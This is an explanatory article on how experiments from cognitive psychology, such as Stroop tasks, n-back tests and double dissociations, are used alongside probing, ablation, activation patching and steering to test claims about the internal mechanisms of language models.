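# Testing claims about the internal mechanisms of language models with experiments from cognitive psychology

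## Background: inferring hidden processes from behaviour and from internal measurements

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers measure and alter a model's internal states to arrive at mechanism claims, which are statements that a model produces a behaviour through particular internal parts doing particular jobs. Cognitive psychologists also try to explain behaviour by describing the processes that produce it, but they can seldom observe a mental process directly. They infer it from how long people take to answer, what interferes with their answers and what errors they make. Some researchers now run the same kinds of experiment on language models,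 where they can compare the inference with measurements of the model's internal states.

Correct answers are a poor guide to the mechanism that produced them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can give the same output for every input and still run very different computations. Suppose a model reads a list of café orders (Anna ordered tea, Clara coffee, Ben soup, David bread and Carla rice) and is asked what Clara ordered. It could answer "coffee" by position, retrieving the second order because Clara is the second customer. It could also answer by name, matching "Clara" in the question to "Clara" in the list and retrieving the order that goes with her. The two procedures agree on every question when they run perfectly, but they make different errors. A position procedure that is slightly off retrieves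 a neighbouring order, Anna's tea or Ben's soup, whereas a name procedure that is slightly off matches a similar name and retrieves Carla's rice.

The claim that a model uses the name procedure is about the steps the model carries out. A full claim about the mechanism also specifies which parts of the network carry out those steps, and that requires different evidence.

### Three designs from human psychology

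Neuropsychologists compare patients whose injuries spare different abilities. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known as patient H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could still repeat a short string of digits but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the patient K.F., who could repeat only a digit or two but learned word lists normally. Many psychologists took this contrast, called a double dissociation, as evidence that short-term and long-term memory depend on partly separate systems.

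Interference tasks can be used with uninjured people. The experimenter adds irrelevant or outdated information that competes with the correct response and observes how performance gets worse. In the best-known example, Stroop's *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), people named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, such as "red" in green ink. They were much slower than when they named plain patches of colour, but had little trouble with the reverse task of reading the words and ignoring the ink. A theory of attention has to explain this asymmetry. People could not have simply shut out whatever they were told to ignore, because then neither task would have slowed them.

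Errors can be just as informative. A child who writes 42 − 18 = 36 has probably not guessed, because taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column gives 36. The same child should get 58 − 12 right and should write 54 for 71 − 25. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* reports that studies Brown and Burton published in 1978 found a surprisingly large variety of such "bugs", local misconceptions that cause systematic errors. Brown and Van Lehn describe how their group then used diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of students and catalogue precisely defined subtraction bugs. Researchers can learn more about what a child is doing from a bug than from a score of 60 per cent, because the bug lets them predict each digit of the child's wrong answers to new problems.

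### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are almost all transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that models usually have between 10 and 100 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

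The vector at each position, as it travels up through the layers, is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it:

state after the layer = state before + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward step takes the sum from the attention step as its input. Because every part adds to a shared running total, an experimenter can delete or replace one part's contribution without directly changing the rest, although the change then affects what later layers add.

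Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several, working in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. The weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. In the café example, a head at the end of the question might put nearly all its weight on "coffee" and so copy that word forward. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of a model's retrieval of facts to them. A circuit is a subset of these components that together carry out a task.

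### Four ways to examine a model's internal states

**Probing** tests whether a model's internal states contain a piece of information. The researcher records the states for many inputs, labels each input (say, with the customer's place in the list) and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a classifier can recover the information. As a check, the researcher can train the same classifier on random labels. Barez and colleagues explain that if it does nearly as well on those, its success may reflect its capacity to fit patterns.

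Even when a probe clearly finds information in a model, the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from human vision. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a model might answer the café questions using customers' names, even though a probe could accurately decode each customer's position.

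**Ablation**, the artificial counterpart of a brain lesion, tests whether a component is needed. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model performs worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Neither version shows whether a component is specific to the task being studied, so an attention head that helps to process any English sentence will also look necessary for café orders.

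The rest of the system may also compensate when a part is disabled. Hu and colleagues describe a case in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. In language models, later components can make up for part of what is missing within a single run, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so the remaining effect understated the component's importance by a factor of about three.

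**Activation patching** replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one state with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so the patch leaves information about these unchanged, which ablation cannot do.

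Patching a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a broken state into a working run tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not repair the answer, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone repairs the answer, but corrupting A alone does not break it. In one of these cases, an experimenter who patched one component at a time and in only one direction would find C but miss both A and B.

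With well-chosen prompts, a patch can distinguish between rival procedures. Suppose the run to be altered uses the café list and asks about Clara. The other run uses a new list, in which Carla comes fourth and ordered milk, and asks about Carla. One state from the end of the second prompt is then copied into the first run. The answer that run gives will depend on what the copied state contains, with a different answer for each possibility.

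| Answer after the patch | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|
| Bread (fourth in the café list) | A position |
| Rice (Carla's order in the café list) | A name |
| Milk (Carla's order in the new list) | The finished answer |
| Coffee (no change) | Nothing the answer depended on, or something other parts made up for |

**Steering** adds a direction to the internal state while the model runs. A common method takes the average state over prompts that produce one behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that produce another, and adds a multiple of the difference. Researchers have used such directions to make models refuse requests or comply with them. Success shows that the altered state is sufficient to change the output, but not that the model ordinarily produces that output the same way. The added vector may disturb several features at once or act through a pathway that normally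 plays no part. Patching has the same weakness, since a measurable patching effect can flow through dormant or parallel pathways, as *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) notes.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate which claims different kinds of evidence support. A probe can show that refusal is decodable at a layer, and an intervention can show that a change at that layer alters refusal under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that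 several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network. It is unclear whether as many explanations would fit a large model, since nobody can list all the candidates, but complete access to the internals evidently does not guarantee a unique answer.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. In the café list example, the problem is to return the named customer's order. Looking up the order by position and looking it up by name are alternative algorithms, and particular attention heads and feed-forward layers are the implementation.

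*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and places the methods of cognitive psychology at the algorithmic level. Behavioural experiments vary inputs and record outputs, which can help distinguish rival algorithms for the same problem because they tend to fail on different inputs. But two sets of attention heads that run the same algorithm may behave identically. This matters in practice because Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm itself persisted. Behavioural errors could not reveal such a change. Purely behavioural research on models, which some of its practitioners call machine psychology, therefore cannot identify which components run an algorithm.

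Behaviour also reflects the computational level, which can mislead. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent when it was 29. They attribute the gap to how often the two numbers occur in ordinary text, which matters to a system trained to predict text. Similarly, if most wrong answers in a café experiment were "tea", this might be only because the word is common. The experimenter has to rotate the orders among the customers before drawing conclusions about position or name from the errors.

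### When a result counts as evidence

A mechanism claim gains support from a result only if the claim predicts that result better than its rivals do. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks for much the same under the name "mechanism-discriminating evaluation". The likelihood ratio makes the idea exact. It is the probability of the result if one account is true, divided by its probability if the other is true, and it tells a reasoner how far to shift the odds:

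odds after the result = odds before × P(result if name) / P(result if position)

Suppose the two accounts start at even odds, and the model answers 95 of 100 café questions correctly. If a score that high had a probability of 0.9 under each account, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and the odds stay even, so even a score this high gives no reason to prefer one account over the other.

Now look at the mistakes, again with invented numbers.

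| Kind of wrong answer | Probability if the model uses names | Probability if the model uses positions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a customer with a similar name | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Order of a neighbour in the list | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each similar-name error multiplies the odds in favour of names by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Each neighbour error multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, which favours positions. Other errors leave the odds unchanged. If ten mistakes consist of six similar-name errors, two neighbour errors and two others, the combined ratio is 6⁶ × (0.2 / 0.7)², or roughly 3,800 to 1 in favour of names. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they would not be if they came from ten near-copies of one prompt.

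Internal evidence must pass the same test. Suppose a researcher ablates the head that copies the chosen order into the answer, and accuracy falls sharply. Both procedures need that last step, so the ratio is again close to 1, even though the experiment has found a component that matters. The patch between the two lists distinguishes the accounts better, because they predict different words. Hu and colleagues recommend this approach, in which researchers state the operation that a component supposedly performs, then derive which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

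A large ratio can still overstate the support for the favoured account, because it compares only the accounts being considered. For example, a third, vaguer account might predict that the three kinds of error are equally likely. The same ten mistakes favour the name account over this one by a factor of only about 4.

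## Behaviour-only studies: machine psychology and what it leaves open

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in psychological experiments. They first gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, twelve short written problems from the psychological literature. It answered six correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. After small changes to the problems, its answers no longer resembled people's. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 chose A and 7, the correct answer, although most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. A model that had worked out which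 cards could break the rule would have given the same answer both times.

Binz and Schulz put more trust in experiments for which a program generates new problems. One of these, the two-step task, distinguishes two ways of learning. On each round the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and the other planet otherwise, and the player then trades with an alien who may hand over treasure. If a ship bound for X ends up at Y and the player finds treasure there, someone who repeats rewarded choices will pick X again, whereas someone who has learned how the ships behave will pick Y. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after such a win, and Binz and Schulz concluded that it relied on the second strategy. The result counts against simple repetition, but GPT-3 could have made the same choices with a cruder rule, picking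 whichever planet's name last appeared beside treasure.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme for behaviour-only studies. They contrast it with mechanistic interpretability and regard both as valuable. Machine psychologists do not inspect a model's internal mechanisms, though they sometimes draw conclusions about them. They can therefore study very large models and commercial models whose internals are secret. Hagendorff and colleagues want experimenters to start from a hypothesis that predicts one behaviour if the model has a certain ability or representation and another if it does not. Control conditions must rule out other causes of the predicted behaviour. A failure is hard to interpret, because people make mistakes even on calculations they know how to do, and models may too.

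### CogBattery: 54 models and 13 human tasks

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models. The models came from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen, and had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers took human results from a published study, usually with data for each participant. Each model gave one answer per step, always using the most probable token, and invalid answers counted as wrong. The researchers averaged over models and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families, since related models are not independent.

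| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answers that give the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| Flanker: rise in errors with conflict, in percentage points | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| List learning: words recalled on the first trial, out of 16 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| List learning: change in words recalled per trial | +1.5 | −0.3 |
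| False memory: related but unstudied words accepted | 76.5% | 45.1% |

In the text version of the Stroop task, the prompt gives a word and a colour label, and the model has to name the colour. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points for the models and 5 for people. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average drop was only about 9 points, which was not reliably different from the drop for people, and only three of the nine showed more interference than people did. But nine models are a small sample, and an analysis of all the models found no reliable relation between size and interference.

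In the flanker task, participants report the direction of a central arrow among others that point the same way or the opposite way. The average difference between models and people was not reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models scored above chance even when all the arrows pointed the same way, and a model that guesses throughout cannot show interference. The average therefore hid a large effect among those 18, in which conflicting arrows raised errors by 32 points more than in people.

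In the false-memory task, participants study related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and then judge whether they saw other words, including a related lure like "sleep" that was never on the list. Models accepted fewer lures than people did, but much of this apparent resistance to false memories came from models that were bad at the task. People accepted lures far more often than unrelated new words, and this gap was 29 points smaller in the models. Among the 21 models that could tell studied words from unstudied ones at all, the difference from people fell to 6 points and was no longer reliable.

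### One task, different processes

In the list-learning task, people hear the same 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each reading. They have to store the words and later retrieve them, and their scores rise as they learn. In CogBattery, the written list stays in the prompt, so a model can "recall" a word by using its attention heads to copy it from an earlier position. Repeating the list should therefore help it little. The delays before later tests are only labels in the text, so no time passes in which the model could forget the words.

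A high score thus reflects memory in a person and successful rereading in a model. On the recognition test, models accepted 28 per cent of words that had not been on the list, and people accepted 4 per cent. A person who makes this error has probably misremembered, whereas a model still has the list available and has failed to consult it or to follow the instructions. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat the models' scores as a learning curve. Deleting the list before the test would not make the comparison fair, because an ordinary model keeps no other record of what was in its prompt.

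### What the answers say about mechanism

The Stroop errors are more informative than the accuracy. Models got 44.5 per cent of conflict trials wrong and gave the written word on 37.6 per cent of conflict trials, so most errors were not random guesses. At least two explanations fit. The model may understand the task, with the word and the colour competing to determine its answer, or it may have misunderstood the task and simply report the word. Both explanations predict high accuracy when word and colour agree. The average error rate cannot separate them, because all 54 models might give the word on some trials, or some models might always give it while the rest hardly ever do. Repeating the trials with the opposite instruction would help, because a model that ignores the instruction will give the same answers under both.

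Neither account specifies any components. The usual explanation for people is that they have practised reading far more than naming colours, but this does not apply to a test in which the colour is also a word. If large models do show less interference, they might be suppressing the word better or just following instructions more reliably.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether models' scores on tasks with the same psychological label are related. Two working-memory tasks are digit span, which requires repeating strings of digits, and n-back, which requires spotting a letter that matches the one n steps earlier. Scores on them correlated at 0.32 across people but 0.08 across models. They also tried to predict the scores of model families they had left out. Adding results from tasks in the same psychological group did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15 per cent of random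 groupings did at least as well. The name of a human test is therefore not evidence that models have a shared working-memory process, though these results don't rule one out.

Behaviour can also understate what a model's internal states contain. When models rated their confidence in answers to two-choice questions, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's ratings scored 0.71. The probabilities that models assigned to the two options contained information that the ratings hardly reflected, scoring 0.76 in the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues could compute them reliably.

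### Test items in the training data

A model that has read about a famous experiment may reproduce the published result without using the process the experiment was meant to reveal. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for such memorisation in four psychological questionnaires. When they hid the key word in each item, GPT-5 restored 79 per cent of the words, compared with an average of 39 per cent across all 21 models tested. When asked to answer so as to reach a given score, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points per item, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. Some of this could be skill rather than memory, since a good reader can guess a missing word or see which answer sounds extraverted.

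*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for contamination in a collection of 258 experiments by showing models the materials and asking for the title of the original paper. The best performer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, named 29 of 175 titles. The closeness of its guesses to the real titles did not correlate significantly with how well its answers matched people's (r = 0.11). This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn a well-known finding without being able to name its source. Hou and colleagues ran no contamination test.

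The standard remedies are to rewrite the items or generate new ones with a program. Both make it harder to repeat a memorised answer, though a model may still know how people typically behave in that kind of experiment. A large drop in accuracy after rewriting could mean that models had memorised the original text or that they are very sensitive to phrasing. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which covers general knowledge benchmarks, rewording lowered accuracy by 20 points on law questions and by 5 on mathematics.

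### Sensitivity to wording

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports a Stroop-like experiment in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning that competes with the old one. Interference, measured in log-probability, was 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a game and 1.75 when the new meaning was part of a technical document. About four in five observations showed interference under either wording. The direction of the effect was fairly stable, but its size depended heavily on the wording, which is irrelevant to the theory.

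Sometimes a model's answers depend almost entirely on the format of the task. In a CogBattery task designed to measure confidence, models classified strings of letters and then wagered one or two sweets on being right. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same wager, including one that classified 87 per cent of the strings correctly. Hou and colleagues reran the task with the wagers labelled A and B, and then with the labels swapped. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever wager it stood for, so the task mostly measured a preference for a label rather than confidence.

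Swapping labels exposes that kind of bias, and testing many wordings shows which conclusions hold across them. Binz and Schulz tried twelve versions of a gambling task, and GPT-3 beat chance in ten. Checks often cover far fewer wordings. *Towards a psychology of machines* (Ulakci et al., 2025) tested only one alternative wording of each question, replacing "related" with "linked" and "memorability" with "recognizability", and obtained similar results.

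### Unequal instructions

People in experiments usually receive examples, practice and a chance to ask questions. Without these, a model's score may reflect confusion about the task. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on n-back tasks, which require judging whether each letter matches the one n steps earlier. It did badly on 2-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its working memory had a capacity of about three items, similar to people's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) required models to name the earlier letter as well as judge whether it matched. Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter on only 9 per cent of 2-back steps, but nearly always named the letter one step back. It was doing the 1-back task instead, so its errors were not evidence of a memory limit. Gemma 2 27B started correctly and drifted towards 1-back answers about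 halfway through, while Llama 3.1 70B was 99 per cent correct.

Worked examples of every easier version of the task raised Llama's accuracy from 57 to 72 per cent when it had to name the letter ten steps back. But short practice rounds with feedback, which copied the human procedure more closely, cut its accuracy on the 3-back task from 93 to 62 per cent. Asking models to recite the most recent letters before answering also helped, but it changed the task, because people would not have time to do this. Using the same procedure therefore does not guarantee that models and people understand the task equally well, and adjusting the procedure until they do may change what it tests.

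Hu and Lewis also examined attention, and in Qwen 2 72B they found a head that put as much as 72 per cent of its attention on the letter to be retrieved. No head in Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 9 per cent, although Llama did better on the task. High accuracy evidently does not require the attention pattern they expected. Because they did not alter any components, we still don't know what either model relies on.

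Wu and colleagues reduce the inequality by generating the web page for human participants and the prompt for models from one specification. To check the conversion, they had 521 people repeat 15 of the experiments. The new participants' average answers explained 84 per cent of the variance in the original human averages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's explained 62 per cent. Faulty conversion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in those experiments. Nobody tested people on CogBattery's text versions, so the differences it finds between people and models may partly reflect the change of format.

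### No natural reaction times

Stroop's original effect was a delay in responding, and people still get over 90 per cent of conflict trials right. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, so it has no direct counterpart to this delay and researchers have to choose a substitute. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call this choice a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measurement. They warn that a good match under one assumption may disappear under another.

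The most common substitute for response time is the probability of the answer, with a lower probability standing for a slower response. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) uses it to study the benefit of seeing a word again. Repetition cut people's response times from 648 to 539 milliseconds and raised the probabilities in models not trained to follow instructions. Milliseconds and log-probabilities have no common scale, so only the patterns can be compared. They matched only in part, because the time between repetitions affected people's response times but not those models' probabilities.

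Another measure is the number of tokens a model writes when it reasons before answering. De Varda and colleagues argued that this number resembles the effort of thinking in people. Yueqing Hu objected that the text may be a performance that does not reflect the underlying computation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) responds with evidence from arithmetic. Models write more reasoning for problems that require carrying, and changes of format that reduce the extra effort of carrying in people also reduce the extra reasoning in models. The amount of text therefore probably does not depend only on something crude, such as the length of the question. This result does not show that the written steps produce the answer, and Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal states can reveal the answer before the written reasoning begins.

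A third substitute requires looking inside the model. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) tracks how processing develops from layer to layer in 20 open models. These measurements improved predictions of human processing difficulty over those from the final layer alone. The evidence is still correlational, and Shah and colleagues recommend ablation as a next step, to test whether the behaviour changes in the way the psychological theory predicts.

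## What a dissociation can and cannot prove

If ablating part of a language model impairs one ability more than another, the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have inferred separate mechanisms from similar results in patients with brain damage, and have argued for decades about when that inference is justified.

The simplest pattern is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. This is weak evidence for separate processes, because the impaired task may just be harder. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example that many people can walk but hardly run, though both use the same parts of the body. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. If running only demands more of the same legs and lungs, nobody should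 be able to run but not walk.

The patients H.M. and K.F. show how a second patient can challenge a theory that the first one fits. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fitted this theory because he could have lost only the later stage, long-term memory. K.F. had very poor short-term memory. According to the theory, this should have ruined his long-term memory too, but it didn't. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that when Warrington first told Shallice about K.F., Shallice replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

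Davies also says that neuropsychologists who reason this way assume that damage can impair or delete components of the mind but cannot add new ones. They assume too that the undamaged components keep working as before, as far as the damage allows, and that all healthy people have the same basic components, so that two patients can tell us about one normal system. The experimenter must also rule out differences in difficulty between the tasks, which is harder than Teuber's proposal suggests.

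### How one resource can produce a crossover

Suppose that tasks A and B both depend on a single resource, whose level is 1 in a healthy person and falls with damage. As the resource shrinks, performance on B declines steadily, while performance on A stays high at first and then drops sharply.

| Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 30% |

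Two patients can show what looks like a double dissociation even when they differ only in how much of a single resource they have left. A patient with 0.7 of the resource does 20 points better on task A than on task B, and a patient with 0.3 does 20 points better on B than on A. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts.

The patient with 0.3 is also worse at both tasks in the table, which is a warning sign. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients on each task, instead of the tasks within each patient. One patient should do better on A and the other on B. For example, the first might score 90 per cent on A and 30 per cent on B, while the second scores 10 per cent on A and 70 per cent on B. A single resource cannot produce this result if having more of it never lowers performance on either task, because the patient with more would then do at least as well on both.

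That condition can fail. A language model's tendency to repeat words from its prompt might help it recite a list but stop it from suggesting a word that is not on the list. Strengthening the tendency would improve performance on the first task and impair it on the second, and weakening it would do the reverse, so varying a single quantity would satisfy Shallice's test.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stronger criterion, the reversed association. It requires performance on the two tasks to change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Three conditions are enough:

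| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% |

Both scores rise from condition 1 to condition 2, but from condition 2 to condition 3, A rises and B falls. Suppose that one process, with efficiency *p*, determines both scores, and that each score is a monotonic function of *p*, meaning that it either never falls or never rises as *p* increases. If *p* affects both tasks in the same direction, the scores cannot move in opposite directions. If *p* helps one task and hurts the other, the scores cannot rise together. Therefore, no single process of this kind can produce all three rows.

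A reversed association rules out only this, given those assumptions. The argument does not apply to a process that helps a task up to a point and then hurts it, and some interventions on models could work this way. For example, a small amount of steering might improve an answer, while a large amount turns it into nonsense.

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) disproved this in *Beyond Existence* with a counterexample in which the efficiency of a second process depends entirely on that of the first: *p*₂ = −*p*₁². Performance on task A is the sum of the two, *p*₁ − *p*₁². Let performance on task B be *p*₁. As *p*₁ goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, B rises, while A goes from 0.09 to 0.25 and back to 0.09. This is a reversed association, even though *p*₁ determines the efficiency of both processes.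 Inferring independence requires further assumptions, such as that each task uses only one process and that any dependence between the processes is monotonic.

### Networks that break the rule

Artificial neural networks let researchers test the inference on systems whose structure they already know. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a small network that read 40 words by converting letters into features of meaning and then into sounds. "Clean-up" units corrected patterns of meaning that were slightly wrong. Cutting connections from the letter units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Each pattern also occurs in human patients. One patient read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, and another read 13 per cent of abstract words and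 67 per cent of concrete words.

Both parts of the network helped process both types of word. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that concrete words had more features of meaning in this network and so made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections. In his view, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two parts modules. But that label affects what a researcher would predict. Someone who inferred an "abstract word module" from the lesions would wrongly expect the network to still process concrete words normally after that module was completely removed.

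Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier trained networks on regular items, which all followed one rule, and irregular items, which did not. When they damaged small networks, they sometimes found double dissociations. In larger networks they found only a single dissociation, with regular items surviving better. Bullinaria attributes the difference to how much individual connections matter. In a network with 30 units in its middle layer, many single connections contributed more to an output than the net total, because some contributions cancelled others out, so removing one of these connections could flip the answer. This was rare with 100 units.

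The dispute continued with larger networks. Bullinaria later produced a crossover in a network with 100 middle units by showing it irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones and damaging it in two ways. Frequency protected the irregular items while regularity protected the regular ones, and the two kinds of damage shifted this balance at different rates. He asks whether such a careful balance could occur in real life, but notes that irregular words in real languages tend to be common.

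Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network in which every group of units took part in both tasks. It computed a series of numbers from the rule

next value = λ × current value × (1 − previous value)

Plotting each value against the one before gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. The network drew spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05. Damage that mostly removes excitatory connections might reduce the effective λ by 5 per cent, so that the network draws a spiral when it should draw a loop. Damage that mostly removes inhibitory connections might raise it by 5 per cent, so that the network draws a loop when it should draw a spiral. Shallice's comparison fails here because the two kinds of damage change a single quantity in opposite directions. The example also shows that deleting connections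 can increase activity in the rest of the network.

Even when a system has separate parts, a double dissociation can suggest the wrong ones. Chater and Ganis took a simple electronic memory circuit made of seven logic gates. One half of the circuit admits or blocks the input, and the other half stores and outputs it. In one task the circuit repeated each incoming "a" or "b", and in the other it held on to one letter and ignored the rest. Both tasks used both halves. Of 30 possible lesions, 5 destroyed only repetition, 9 destroyed only holding and 16 destroyed both, which would wrongly suggest a separate module for each task. The inference fails partly because damage can turn a gate into a different kind of gate instead of just making it do less of its usual job.

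Double dissociations can also arise by chance. In *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, Juola and Plunkett describe a single-mechanism network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. With enough random lesions, some will hurt A more than B and others will do the opposite. Anyone who sees only the most striking cases, as readers of neuropsychology journals often do, will be misled.

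### Evidence without proof

Davies accepts that networks like these show that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules. He argues that neuropsychology never needed it to, because scientists in every field infer the best available explanation of their data, and the data never entail that explanation. He thinks the networks are valuable because they add rival explanations, which researchers then have to compare.

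The strength of a dissociation as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is under one theory compared with its rival. K.F. was strong evidence because the leading theory of memory implied that such a patient was almost impossible, whereas a theory with two routes into long-term memory could easily explain him. A double dissociation between abstract and concrete words is much weaker evidence for separate modules because Plaut's network also predicts it. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is more sceptical than Davies about the general method, but he also wants each case judged on its merits. He adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it.

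Chater also explains why we may learn very little from the conclusion "separate processes". Some people are allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and others are allergic to peanuts but not prawns. It does not follow that people have a separate digestive system for each food. The body digests both with the same machinery, apart from some chemical details. Likewise, two abilities of a language model could doubly dissociate even if they shared all but two of its attention heads.

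### When the experimenter chooses the lesion

Several of these difficulties are smaller in language models. Two patients may have differed before their injuries, but an experimenter can make two different lesions in exact copies of one model. Patients often recover some abilities through relearning, whereas an ablated model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. The experimenter can also repeat a lesion at many strengths and plot performance on each task against lesion strength. In the example with one resource, the plot would show that performance on A and B falls together, but at different rates.

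The assumption that undamaged parts work as before is more problematic, as an everyday example from Chater shows. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write while sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. Healthy people use the right hand and the legs for both tasks, so the double dissociation arises only because each injury leaves a substitute for one task but not the other.

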